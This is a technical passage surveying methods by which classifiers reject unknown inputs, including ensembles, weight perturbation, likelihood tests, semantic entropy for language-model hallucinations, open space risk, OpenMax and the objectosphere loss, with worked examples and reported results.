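The first two pairs both average to an even split, so their total entropy is the same, ln 2 or about 0.69. When both networks are undecided, as we would expect for an ambiguous garment, all of it is average entropy. When each network is certain of a different class, as we would hope for an owl, all of it is disagreement. But if both networks confidently label the owl a T-shirt, as in the last row, every quantity is zero and no threshold can detect the owl.

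The two parts also may not measure what their names suggest. Every network might split its prediction evenly when shown an owl, which would put the owl in the first row, as if it were an ambiguous garment. The calculation describes how the networks behave, and experiments are needed to test whether that behaviour reflects a shortage of data. The ensemble experiments with letters and photographs measured total entropy, so they support averaging several predictions more than they support using disagreement as a separate score.

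### The 2019 comparison under dataset shift

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was the first large comparison of these methods on data that differ from the training data. It covered images, text and online advertising. The image tests used 16 types of distortion at five strengths each, as well as unrelated datasets. The main focus was calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the inputs to which it gives a confidence of 0.8.

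Calibration got worse for every method as the distortions grew stronger. Ensembles did best on most measures. Five networks gave most of the benefit, though adding more, up to 50, still helped somewhat. Making a single network larger did not help under medium to strong distortion, so the ensembles' advantage did not come simply from having more weights. Dropout usually ranked below ensembles, and when applied only immediately before the last layer, it did worse than an ordinary network on distorted images and house numbers. Gal and Ghahramani had put it there in their digit classifier, following the usual practice at the time.

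Ovadia and colleagues trained text classifiers on ten newsgroups and tested them on ten others and on unrelated sentences. Only ensembles had consistently higher entropy on the unfamiliar newsgroups than on the familiar ones. When trained on digits, most methods gave confident predictions for letters, so taking several predictions did not reliably prevent overconfidence even on this simple task.

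These results are hard to translate into detection rates, because Ovadia and colleagues mostly reported distributions of confidence and entropy for unrelated data. In the photograph test, temperature scaling, which uses a softmax temperature chosen on held-out data from the known classes, produced the highest entropy of any method on house numbers. But a temperature above 1 also raises the entropy of known inputs, so high entropy on unknown inputs does not by itself mean that a threshold separates the two groups well.

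### Perturbing the weights

Dropout and ensembles require a particular kind of training. A third approach takes a finished network and adds noise to its weights. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Known Meets Unknown*, use it as follows:

1. Make B copies of the network, seven or nine in their experiments. In each copy, add random noise to every layer in proportion to how much that layer's weights vary.
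2. Average the copies' predictions for an input.
3. Convert this average and the original prediction to log-odds, log p − log(1 − p), and compute the distance μ between them.
4. Reject the input if μ is at or below a threshold.

The last step reverses the usual assumption, since it rejects the inputs whose predictions change least on average. Zhao and colleagues expect noise to shift the outputs for known inputs in a predictable direction, while the changes for unknown inputs average out to zero. Because the method averages before it compares, changes in opposite directions cancel out. If the original network gives a class a probability of 0.8 and two noisy copies give 0.7 and 0.9, μ is zero. If both copies give 0.6, μ is positive although the copies agree. An ensemble's disagreement score would rank these two cases in the opposite order.

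The log-odds may also contribute to the reversal. A fall in probability from 0.999 to 0.99 lowers the log-odds by 2.3, but an equal fall from 0.6 lowers them by only 0.04. Most known inputs have very confident predictions, so a tiny change in probability can give them a large μ.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may fail when unknown inputs closely resemble known classes, because the values of μ for the two groups then overlap. They attribute this to the overlap between the classes rather than to the measure. To address it, they first treat the inputs with the lowest μ as examples of the unknown, train a classifier to separate these from the known training data, and apply it to the remaining inputs. They then add the inputs it rejects to the unknown examples and train a decision tree to classify the rest as known or unknown.

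They tested the method on three datasets of network traffic from industrial control systems, with half of the classes in each held out as unknown. The figures are overall accuracy, counting both correct labels for known inputs and correct rejections:

| Dataset | Perturbation alone | With both stages |
|---|---|---|
| SCADA | 72.0% | 99.96% |
| GAS | 73.0% | 95.3% |
| ELECTRA | 99.65% | 99.66% |

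On two of the three datasets, most of the method's success comes from the added stages. These stages learn from a pool of incoming inputs that already contains the unknown classes, so they are closer to training with negative examples than to applying a threshold to predictions. Zhao and colleagues also chose the threshold and the noise level using validation data that included the same unknown classes as the test data. A system can't use either approach if it must decide whether to reject an unknown input before it has seen any others of that kind.

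### Poor reconstructions and unlikely inputs

Generative models offer two further warning signs, which depend on the input itself rather than on its class probabilities. The first is a large reconstruction error. An autoencoder compresses an image x into a short code and rebuilds it as x̂, and the rejection score is the difference between the two, such as the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖². A network that has learned to rebuild only clothes should do badly on an owl. In some versions, the part that rebuilds the image also receives the predicted class, so it would have to rebuild an owl labelled "T-shirt" as a T-shirt. The score can miss unknown images if the network has learned to copy edges and textures well enough to rebuild almost anything. It can also wrongly reject a known garment if the network rebuilds its intricate pattern poorly.

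The second sign is a low likelihood. A generative model can estimate an input's probability density, or how common such inputs are in the training distribution. Since at least 1994, researchers have proposed refusing to classify any input whose density is too low. This seems better founded than a threshold on confidence, because it directly tests whether the input resembles the training data.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that rejecting images with low likelihood can fail completely. They trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and computed the likelihood of pictures of house numbers. They report likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower value means a more likely image. New photographs from CIFAR-10 averaged 3.46 and house numbers averaged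 2.39. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so the density is higher for house numbers by a factor of about 2 to the power of 3,300. Any threshold that accepted most of the CIFAR-10 photographs would also accept nearly all the house numbers.

A model trained on Fashion-MNIST also assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to new pictures of clothes, at 1.83 bits per dimension against 2.96. Two other types of generative model had the same problem as Glow. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the photographs. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues explain the difference in likelihood by the averages and variances of the two sets of images, together with the curvature of the model's density. These can raise the likelihood of images whose content is unrelated to the training data.

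The finding rules out a simple threshold on these likelihoods as a general test for unknown inputs, but it does not rule out every use of generative models. Mundt and colleagues consider generative modelling a key component of systems that must handle unknown data, and base their approach on variational Bayesian inference.

### Sampling several answers from a language model

Language models write free text instead of choosing from a list of classes, but one can still ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers vary. Differences in wording complicate this, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) present in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deals with this in three steps:

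1. Sample several answers from the same model, ten in most of their experiments, changing only the random seed.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which another language model judges.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and compute the entropy over the groups. Where a service gives no probabilities, use the share of answers in each group.

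*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) illustrates this with a question about the capital of Canada and the answers "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". If the four answers are weighted equally, the three meanings have shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the semantic entropy is 1.04. Four differently worded answers that all meant Ottawa would have a semantic entropy of zero. Entropy computed over exact wordings would be 1.39 in both cases.

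Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect confabulations, meaning answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that ignores meaning. AUROC is the probability that a random correct answer has a lower entropy than a random wrong one.

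The grouping sometimes goes wrong. When one answer gave a launch date as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998, the method counted two meanings and flagged a correct answer. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) describes two later methods that try to avoid such sharp divisions. Kernel Language Entropy replaces the groups with degrees of similarity, and EigenScore turns each answer into a vector and measures how widely the vectors spread.

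Better grouping does not help when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. If all four answers had been versions of "Toronto", the semantic entropy would have been zero, just as for Ottawa. Farquhar and colleagues say the method is not meant to detect such errors. *Semantic Energy* (2025) attributes the failure to semantic entropy measuring only aleatoric uncertainty, and proposes an energy score instead. The answers all come from the same weights, unlike those of an ensemble, whose networks differ. Variation among them therefore reveals a gap in knowledge only if the trained model spreads its probability over several answers.

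Consistent errors are common on some questions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, and found an AUROC of only 0.58. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five language models before and after training to follow instructions. On about 22,000 factual questions, each model gave between 38 and 104 wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 before this training, and between 560 and 2,061 after it. When they resampled such errors from the instruction-trained models, 68% repeated the same false name. They report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 to 0.51 after the training.

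Instruction training alone cannot explain the fall to 0.51, because the models that Farquhar and colleagues used to get 0.79 had also been instruction-trained. Part of the difference may come from the sampling. Huang and colleagues resampled answers that were already nearly certain, and they used a temperature of 0.7 instead of 1, which makes answers less varied. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) also found more high-certainty wrong answers at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

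*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) tested nine instruction-trained models and found that in between 16% and 47% of wrong answers, the model had given the correct concept a probability of at least 0.2 at the decisive step. If each new sample had a 0.2 chance of producing the correct concept, it would appear at least once in ten samples about 89% of the time.

But a model can fail to answer a familiar kind of question because it lacks a single fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes asking three popular models for the title of a particular researcher's dissertation, which none of them got right. A model can also answer a question in an unfamiliar format correctly every time. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) notes that refusals such as "I don't know" have low entropy, so an entropy score cannot distinguish them from confident correct answers. Semantic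 entropy is therefore closer to classification with a reject option than to open set recognition, and its AUROC of 0.79 measures how well it predicts errors, not how well it detects new kinds of input.

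## The argument that rejection must bound the open space

The oldest objection to predictive anomalies grew out of classification with a reject option, the task that semantic entropy resembles. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, analysed the tradeoff between errors and rejections when a system refuses inputs whose largest class probability is too low. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* expresses the rule in terms of losses, with the classifier abstaining whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining. If a wrong label has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of 0.1, a classifier should reject every input whose largest class probability is below 0.9.

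Chow's rule handles ambiguity between known classes, and it assumes that every input belongs to one of them and that the probabilities are right. Under these assumptions, Chow could calculate the error rate directly from the rejection rates. An input whose largest probability is 0.98 has a 2% chance of getting a wrong label, so a hundred such inputs should produce two errors. But if ten of the hundred are owls that a clothing classifier labels as T-shirts, about twelve labels will be wrong, and the extra errors can't be detected from the confidences.

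Matan, Kiang and colleagues (1990), in *Handwritten character recognition using neural network architectures*, ran into a related problem. According to *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018), they noted that softmax can give a class a high score even when its logit is low. They therefore trained their network with a constant α in the denominator:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(α) + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ))

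The probabilities of the known classes now add up to less than one, and Matan and colleagues treated the remainder as the probability of "none of the above". Ordinary softmax gives a confidence of 0.99 for both the logits 9, 4, 3 and the logits 3, −2, −3. With α = 5, the confidences fall to 0.97 and 0.12.

This is close to the energy score that Liu, Owens and colleagues proposed thirty years later. If N is the negative energy, log Σₖ exp(zₖ), the probability of "none of the above" equals 1 / (1 + exp(N − α)), so a threshold on it accepts and rejects the same inputs as a threshold on energy. The constant also affects training, because the loss now falls when all the logits of an input rise together, which favors raising the logits of known inputs above α.

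### Open space risk

Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues (2013) stated the objection mathematically in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. They started from support vector machines, which in their simplest version separate two classes with a plane and assign everything on one side to the class of interest. In their illustration, a plane separates dogs from frogs and birds. A raccoon far from all the training pictures, but on the dogs' side of the plane, is classified as a dog. The region labelled "dog" extends to infinity, although the training pictures occupy only a small part of it.

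Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, spell out the definition. Draw a small ball of radius r around each training example of a class, and one very large ball S around all of them. The open space O is everything in S outside the small balls. If f(x) is 1 where a classifier accepts an input as a member of the class and 0 elsewhere, the open space risk is

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

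Open space risk, R_O, is the share of the accepted space that lies far from the training examples. A classifier could reduce this risk to zero by rejecting everything, so Scheirer and colleagues also count errors on the training data. They define open set recognition as finding a function f that minimises R_O(f) + λR_E(f), where R_E is the error on the training data and λ is the weight given to it.

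The denominator varies between publications, and the choice changes the results. Boult and colleagues divide the accepted open space by the accepted space near the training examples instead of by all the accepted space. Scheirer and colleagues analyse a method of their own that adds a second plane parallel to the first and accepts only the strip between them. They divide by the volume of the whole outer ball and conclude that the strip has zero risk, because its share of that volume becomes negligible. Under their general definition, the risk would approach 1, since almost all of an infinitely long strip is far from the data. The table shows what happens in two or more dimensions as the outer ball grows.

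| Accepted open space divided by | Everything on one side of a plane | Strip between two planes | Finite region around the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accepted space | Approaches 1 | Approaches 1 | Stays below 1 |
| All space in the outer ball | Approaches ½ | Approaches 0 | Approaches 0 |
| Accepted space near the training examples | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | Stays finite |

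Only the ratio in the last row can be unbounded, because the other two cannot exceed 1. Newer work does not use that ratio consistently. *Open Set Recognition for Random Forest* (2024) still defines the risk as a fraction of all the space that a model assigns to known classes.

The argument against predictive anomalies uses the ratio of Boult and colleagues. An unknown input can fall anywhere in open space, however far from the training data, so a rule that accepts an infinite amount of open space has unbounded risk. A threshold on softmax confidence is such a rule, so it does not solve open set recognition, no matter how well it does on a particular test.

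### Why a confidence threshold accepts distant inputs

A classifier with a single input number x and two classes, A and B, illustrates the problem. Its logits are x for A and −x for B, so the boundary between the classes is at x = 0 and the confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−2|x|)). The confidence is above 0.9 when |x| exceeds ½ ln 9, or about 1.1. A threshold of 0.9 therefore rejects inputs between −1.1 and 1.1 and accepts all others, including x = 1,000,000.

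Suppose the training examples of class A fill the interval from 2 to 4, and open space begins at a distance of 1 from them. The accepted space near the examples then runs from 1.1 to 5, and everything beyond 5 is accepted open space. Both versions of the risk for class A depend on how far out one looks:

| Outer limit | Share of accepted space that is open | Accepted open space divided by accepted nearby space |
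|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.56 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 255 |

A stricter threshold does not help. At 0.999 the classifier rejects every input below 3.45, including most of the interval that contains its training examples, but it still accepts 1,000,000. Raising the threshold rejects more inputs near the boundary between the classes, but the open space that worries Scheirer and colleagues lies on the other side of the data.

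The other single-prediction scores behave the same way. Entropy falls towards zero as x grows. The maximum logit equals |x| and the negative energy is almost the same, so both rank an input at 1,000 as far more familiar than any training example. The constant of Matan and colleagues only moves the cut-off. With α = 5 and a threshold of 0.9, this classifier accepts everything beyond 7.2. Rejecting inputs whose maximum logit is too high would solve the problem in one dimension, but if the inputs had a second coordinate that did not affect the logits, the accepted region would still contain two infinite strips.

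Comparing several predictions also fails to reject inputs in infinite regions. For example, two networks might separate two classes in a plane with straight lines that cross at an angle of 10 degrees. Far from the crossing point, the networks disagree only in the two wedges between the lines, which cover 20 of the 360 degrees. In all other directions, they agree on a class with a confidence close to 1.

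Real networks are not linear, but Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large group of them behaves in the same way. ReLU is the function max(0, t), which many networks apply between their layers. A network of this type divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Hein and colleagues follow an input that moves away from the origin in a straight line:

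1. The input can cross only finitely many regions, so it eventually enters one that it never leaves.
2. In that last region, each logit changes at a constant rate.
3. The logit that rises fastest relative to the others pulls steadily ahead of them.
4. Its softmax probability approaches 1.

The result holds for almost every direction, provided that no two logits change identically within a region. Hein and colleagues call this condition very weak and can hardly imagine a normally trained network that violates it. They add that using a softmax temperature, as ODIN does, does not make these inputs detectable. In the example with logits x and −x, a temperature of 1,000 moves the point where confidence reaches 0.9 from x = 1.1 to about x = 1,100, and the classifier still accepts every input beyond that point.

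Softmax alone does not cause the problem, however. In the same paper, Hein and colleagues analyse radial basis function networks, whose logits are weighted sums of bumps centred on the training examples. Far from every example, the bumps shrink towards zero, so the logits become nearly equal and softmax assigns nearly equal probabilities to the classes. Their theorem gives a distance beyond which this holds. For ten classes, bumps of the form exp(−d²) and weights that differ between any two classes by at most 10 in total, every probability lies between 0.09 and 0.11 once the input is more than about 2.2 from all training examples. A confidence threshold on such a network therefore accepts inputs only from a finite region.

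The argument therefore applies to how a model computes its scores, not to the use of a threshold. Bendale and Boult prove that a simple threshold can bound the open space if the score is a sum of positive terms that each decrease with distance from the known examples. Each term exceeds its threshold only in a finite region, and the union of finitely many such regions is also finite. They warn that many rejection rules lack this property, including one that rejects inputs close to the plane of a linear support vector machine.

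### OpenMax

OpenMax applies this idea to a network that developers have already trained with softmax. Its reference points are the average outputs of the known classes, and in the original version these are averages of the logits. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* explains the choice with pictures of sharks. A hammerhead also produces high logits for the great white shark and for whales, but not for baseballs, so the whole pattern of logits is informative. The method has five steps:

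1. For each class, average the logits of all training examples that the network classified correctly.
2. Measure how far these examples are from their average, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances.
3. For a new input, use the fitted curves to turn its distance from each of the top-ranked classes into a probability that it is an outlier for that class.
4. Reduce the logits of these classes, most strongly where the outlier probability is high and the class ranks near the top. The sum of the amounts removed becomes the logit of an extra class, "unknown".
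5. Apply softmax to all the classes, including the extra one. Reject the input if "unknown" comes first or if the winning probability is below a threshold.

The second step uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values. Typical examples reveal little about where a class ends, so only the farthest ones enter the fit. The Weibull curve gives the outlier probability at distance d as

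F(d) = 1 − exp(−((d − c)/b)^κ)

for distances above c, where c, b and κ come from the fit. With c = 4, b = 2 and κ = 2, the distances 5, 6 and 8 have outlier probabilities of 0.22, 0.63 and 0.98.

A small example shows why the pattern matters. Suppose the classes are T-shirt, shirt and boot, and T-shirts have average logits of 10, 6 and 0, because shirts look similar. Someone then constructs a meaningless image that raises only the first logit. Bendale and Boult reduce the logit with rank i among the top m by a share of (m − i)/m times its outlier probability, so with m = 3 the largest possible reductions are two thirds, one third and nothing. If the ordinary T-shirt is an outlier only for the other classes, and the constructed image is an outlier for all of them, the results are:

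| Input | Logits | Softmax confidence | OpenMax: T-shirt | OpenMax: unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary T-shirt | 10, 6, 0 | 0.98 | 0.997 | 0.0003 |
| Constructed image | 10, 0, 0 | 0.9999 | 0.03 | 0.96 |

The competing logits are lower for the meaningless image than for the T-shirt, so softmax assigns the image higher confidence, and OpenMax rejects it.

Bendale and Boult ran their experiments on AlexNet, an image classifier with about 57% accuracy on the thousand ImageNet classes. They tested it on 50,000 pictures from these classes, 15,000 from 360 categories that a newer edition of ImageNet had dropped, and 15,000 "fooling" images. Other researchers had generated the fooling images by computer so that networks would assign them with near certainty to classes that people don't see in them. OpenMax handled 9,847 more images correctly than the unmodified network and 3,450 more than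 softmax with its best threshold, gains of 12.3 and 4.3 percentage points.

A plain threshold on softmax thus accounted for 6,397 of the 9,847 additional correct results, or about two thirds. The test also favoured OpenMax, because nearly a fifth of the images were fooling images, which people had built to get high confidence. Bendale and Boult chose the settings using a sample of images from unknown classes, but no fooling images. Fitting the Weibull distribution to more than 20 distances per class led OpenMax to reject more unknown and fooling images, but also too many images from known classes.

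OpenMax still uses an uncertainty threshold, so it combines a distance test with a test for anomalies in the prediction. Bendale and Boult explain that an unknown species of shark may produce low logits in nearly the same pattern as a known species, so its distance from the known species' average is small. The last step therefore also rejects inputs whose highest probability is low.

### How far the guarantee reaches

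Bendale and Boult prove that OpenMax limits open space risk, but only in the space of logits, where it measures distance. Many images can have the same logits. If a network computed a single feature x₁ + x₂, every later step, including OpenMax, would treat the inputs (3, 0) and (1003, −1000) identically, although they are far apart. A finite region of logits can therefore correspond to an infinite region of inputs. In their earlier work on linear transformations, Bendale and Boult extended a bound from the transformed space to the original one by confining all inputs to a large ball. Even then, any remaining risk may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions that the transformation removes.

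The proof also seems to need positive logits. Suppose a distant input has logits of −100, −200 and −300, with an outlier probability of 1 for every class. Removing two thirds of the first logit raises it to −33, while the "unknown" class gets the sum of the amounts removed from all the logits, which is −133. The first class then gets a probability of almost 1. Ordinary images may never produce such logits, but the guarantee is meant for unusual inputs.

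The argument is weaker when inputs have a finite range. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have fixed limits and cannot grow indefinitely. To test whether these limits prevent overconfidence, they started from random noise and multiplied all pixel values by the same factor until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three classifiers of house numbers and small photographs. After they clipped the values to the permitted range, confidence was still above 95% for between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images.

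The valid range therefore contains many meaningless images with confident labels, including the fooling images. But someone has to search for these images, since a camera is unlikely to produce them by accident. The theorem applies more directly to inputs without natural limits, where a classifier can become more confident as an error in the input grows. For example, a broken sensor can report almost any number, and a laboratory value in the wrong unit may be a thousand times too large.

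Earlier definitions by Boult's group required an algorithm to have provably bounded open space risk. The new definitions in *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (Jafarzadeh, Dhamija and colleagues, 2020), which Boult co-authored, take this bound for granted because almost any algorithm can now claim one. Modern networks that normalise the length of their features turn bounded inputs into bounded features. If almost every method meets the requirement, it no longer separates OpenMax from a confidence threshold. The amount of open space a method accepts matters instead, but few researchers can calculate it.

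Researchers who kept the concept have often changed it to make it usable. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) notes that the risk is often difficult to analyse quantitatively because the unknown classes are absent from training. *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* (2020) argues that class probability fades in all directions from the known data in only a few shallow models, and redefines open space through the activations of a deep network. *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls a direct bound nearly impossible and instead trains a network to keep a minimum distance between known examples and negative ones. That method may work well, but it controls only the distance to the negative examples that developers collected, not to other unknown inputs.

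### Volume is not probability

Open space risk measures volume, but a user cares how often unknown inputs arrive and get a known label. Scheirer and colleagues connect the two by assuming that probability is proportional to volume. They base this on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to alternatives when there is no reason to prefer any of them. They present their ratio as only one theoretical possibility, and say that other definitions could include class frequencies or the severity of errors but would need more assumptions.

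The assumption is doubtful for images. In a space with a thousand dimensions, increasing a ball's radius by 1% multiplies its volume by about 21,000, so nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, whatever its radius. Nearly all possible arrangements of pixels look like noise, while the unknown inputs that reach a real system are mostly photographs of objects. A method could therefore accept a large volume of noise but rarely encounter any in use, or accept only a tiny region that still contains every image of an unknown class, such as owls.

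Hein and colleagues provide a test of how much empty space matters in practice. They trained networks to spread their probability evenly over the classes for noise images, and also for the most confidently labelled image they could find near each noise image. Accuracy on known classes hardly changed. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC of the confidence score changed as follows:

| Unknown inputs | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
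|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| House numbers | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Photographs from CIFAR-100 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Photographs of classrooms | 0.87 | 0.86 |

The training almost eliminated high confidence on noise and helped greatly with images of house numbers, but it did not help with new kinds of photographs. It also did not remove the mathematical problem. Hein and colleagues could still reach 99.9% confidence by scaling up noise, although the median scaling factor needed rose from 8 to 45.

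Unknown inputs may even tend to lie nearer the origin than the known data, rather than farther out, where the argument places its emphasis. Dhamija and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits and gave it characters from Devanagari, a script used for Hindi. The feature vectors had an average length of 95 for the digits and 32 for the unknown characters. The unknown characters were therefore closer to the origin, where the regions of the ten digits meet and confidence is lowest. Most of them still got a high confidence, and many overlapped with the digits. Jafarzadeh and colleagues cite the view that such overlap is at least as serious a problem for deep networks as very distant features.

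Bounding the volume of the accepted region does not prevent unknown inputs from falling inside it. The generative models of the previous section can be used to accept only inputs whose probability density exceeds a threshold t. Because the density integrates to one over the whole space, the accepted region has a volume of at most 1/t. Rejecting images with a low density under Glow therefore meets the requirement of bounded space, but it fails to reject the house numbers that Nalisnick and colleagues tested.

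### The objectosphere loss

If bounded risk is not enough for good rejection, it may not be necessary either. Dhamija and colleagues built a method on their observation that unknown inputs tend to have short feature vectors. They train with negative examples and define two losses. The entropic open-set loss is the usual one for known inputs. For a negative example it is

−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ

which is smallest when all K classes have the same probability. The objectosphere loss adds a term that depends on the length of the feature vector φ:

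- for a known input, λ · max(ξ − ‖φ‖, 0)², which penalises any length below ξ;
- for a negative example, λ · ‖φ‖², which penalises any length above zero.

If the final layer has no constant terms, a feature vector of zero makes all logits zero and so all probabilities equal. Dhamija and colleagues prove that the objectosphere loss of a negative example is lowest only at that vector. The entropic loss alone can also be lowest at other points, where a small change in the features might quickly make the network confident. In the experiment with Devanagari characters, the average entropy of the unknown inputs rose from 0.32 with ordinary training to 2.03 with the objectosphere loss, out of a possible 2.30.

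Dhamija and colleagues compared both losses with ordinary softmax training and with an extra background class. The negative examples were handwritten letters for the digit classifiers and images from half of the broad categories in CIFAR-100 for the photograph classifiers. The figures give the share of known inputs that a network accepts and labels correctly at the threshold where it accepts 1% of the unknown inputs. They are points on the open-set classification rate curve, which Dhamija and colleagues introduced.

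| Known inputs | Unknown inputs | Softmax | Background class | Entropic loss | Objectosphere loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Devanagari characters | 8% | 75% | 96% | 97% |
| Digits | Printed letters | 50% | 91% | 95% | 96% |
| Digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | 93% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 46% | 48% | 43% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Other half of CIFAR-100 | 23% | 34% | 35% | 36% |

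The gains over softmax on digits are very large, but only the last three methods used negative examples, so the background class is a fairer baseline. The objectosphere loss reached 97% on Devanagari, compared with 75% for the background class, but only 36% on new photographs, compared with 34%. Multiplying the confidence by the length of the feature vector raised the objectosphere result on photographs to 43%.

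When Dhamija and colleagues trained the digit classifier with handwritten letters as negative examples, it became robust to photographs, but training with photographs did not make it robust to letters. Negative examples that resemble the known classes therefore seem to be more useful for training.

None of this limits open space risk. The loss makes the feature vectors of known inputs longer and sets no upper limit on their length. An input whose feature vector is twice as long as a typical digit's has larger gaps between its logits and so a higher confidence, and multiplying that confidence by the length raises its score further. The accepted region therefore extends to infinity in feature space, as it does for ordinary softmax.

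Boult and colleagues concede that the objectosphere loss beat OpenMax in practice, even though its risk is unbounded. The concession is more credible because Boult helped develop both methods. The comparison was uneven because OpenMax uses no negative examples, so it is weak evidence of which method would do better without them. But it shows that a method can violate the formal requirement and still reject unknown inputs better than one that satisfies it. Boult and colleagues consider existing techniques, including the open set algorithms that provably bound the risk, to be insufficient, especially for deep networks.

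Another kind of theory aims to limit errors directly. *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning* (2021) places open space risk alongside work on "probably approximately correct" guarantees, under which a method's error will, with high probability, stay below a chosen level. Such a guarantee concerns the inputs a system is likely to receive, so it is closer to what a user needs than a limit on volume. But it requires some assumption about those inputs, which Scheirer and colleagues wanted to avoid.

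### Why anomaly detection alone is not enough

A confidence threshold may fail because it ignores distance, but Boult and colleagues argue that putting an anomaly detector in front of the classifier to reject everything unusual fails too. They say anomaly detection does not balance rejection against correct classification. The formal definition of open set recognition includes both open space risk and error on known classes, and a detector alone addresses only the open space risk.

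In the extreme case, a detector that accepts only exact copies of the training images accepts no open space, but it also rejects every new T-shirt. Bendale and Boult raise the same concern about their own theorems, which guarantee that some threshold has zero open space risk. At that threshold, the classifier may hardly recognise anything beyond its training examples.

Less extreme detectors can also differ in ways that detection scores do not measure. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of garments correctly, and two detectors each reject 5% of garments and 99% of strangers. The garments that the first detector rejects are all ones the classifier would have labelled correctly, so only 85% of all garments still get the right label. The garments that the second rejects are all ones the classifier would have got wrong, so 90% still get the right label and half of the wrong labels are removed. The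 second therefore makes a better open set system, although the two are equally good as detectors.

The objection therefore applies to a detector that developers choose and tune without regard to the classifier. Developers can avoid this problem by setting the detector's threshold based on the whole system's results. A confidence threshold has an advantage here because confidence tends to be lower when the classifier is wrong, so the known inputs it rejects are disproportionately ones the classifier would have mislabeled.

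## The case that a better classifier is enough

A classifier tends to be less confident when it is wrong, and any label it gives an unknown input is wrong. A more accurate classifier might therefore also be better at rejecting unknown inputs, without any special mechanism. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) make the strongest case for this view in *Open-Set Recognition*. They found that accuracy on known classes and detection of unknown ones usually rise together. This may seem surprising, since a network that fits its known classes very closely may have learned little that is useful for anything else.

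### Accuracy and rejection rise together

Their first experiment used a small image network and the field's standard datasets, from handwritten digits to Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. They trained on some classes, treated others as unknown, and repeated this for five choices of classes. They compared ordinary training with two versions of ARPL, a specialised method that learns a point for each class representing everything outside it, and measures how far an input is from these points. Across all these experiments, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95, where 1 would mean a perfect straight line.

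Part of that figure simply reflects differences between datasets. Digits are easy to classify and unknown digits are easy to detect, while Tiny ImageNet is hard in both respects. It is more informative to keep the dataset fixed and change only the training, which Vaze and colleagues did on Tiny ImageNet. Each row keeps the changes of the rows above it, and an epoch is one pass through the training data:

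| Change to the training | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC of the maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, simple settings | 64.3% | 0.696 |
| 200 epochs, better learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 0.748 |
| Stronger random changes to the images | 79.8% | 0.766 |
| 600 epochs | 82.5% | 0.782 |
| Learning-rate warm-up and label smoothing | 84.2% | 0.830 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 85.3% | 0.840 |

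The correlation between accuracy and AUROC here was 0.93, but the two did not rise in proportion. The better schedule and longer training in the second row added 13.4 points of accuracy and 0.052 of AUROC. Warm-up and label smoothing added only 1.7 points of accuracy but 0.048 of AUROC, nearly all of it after label smoothing was added. Label smoothing lowers the target probability of the correct class slightly below 1 and spreads the rest over all classes. It seems to help rejection in a way that accuracy doesn't capture.

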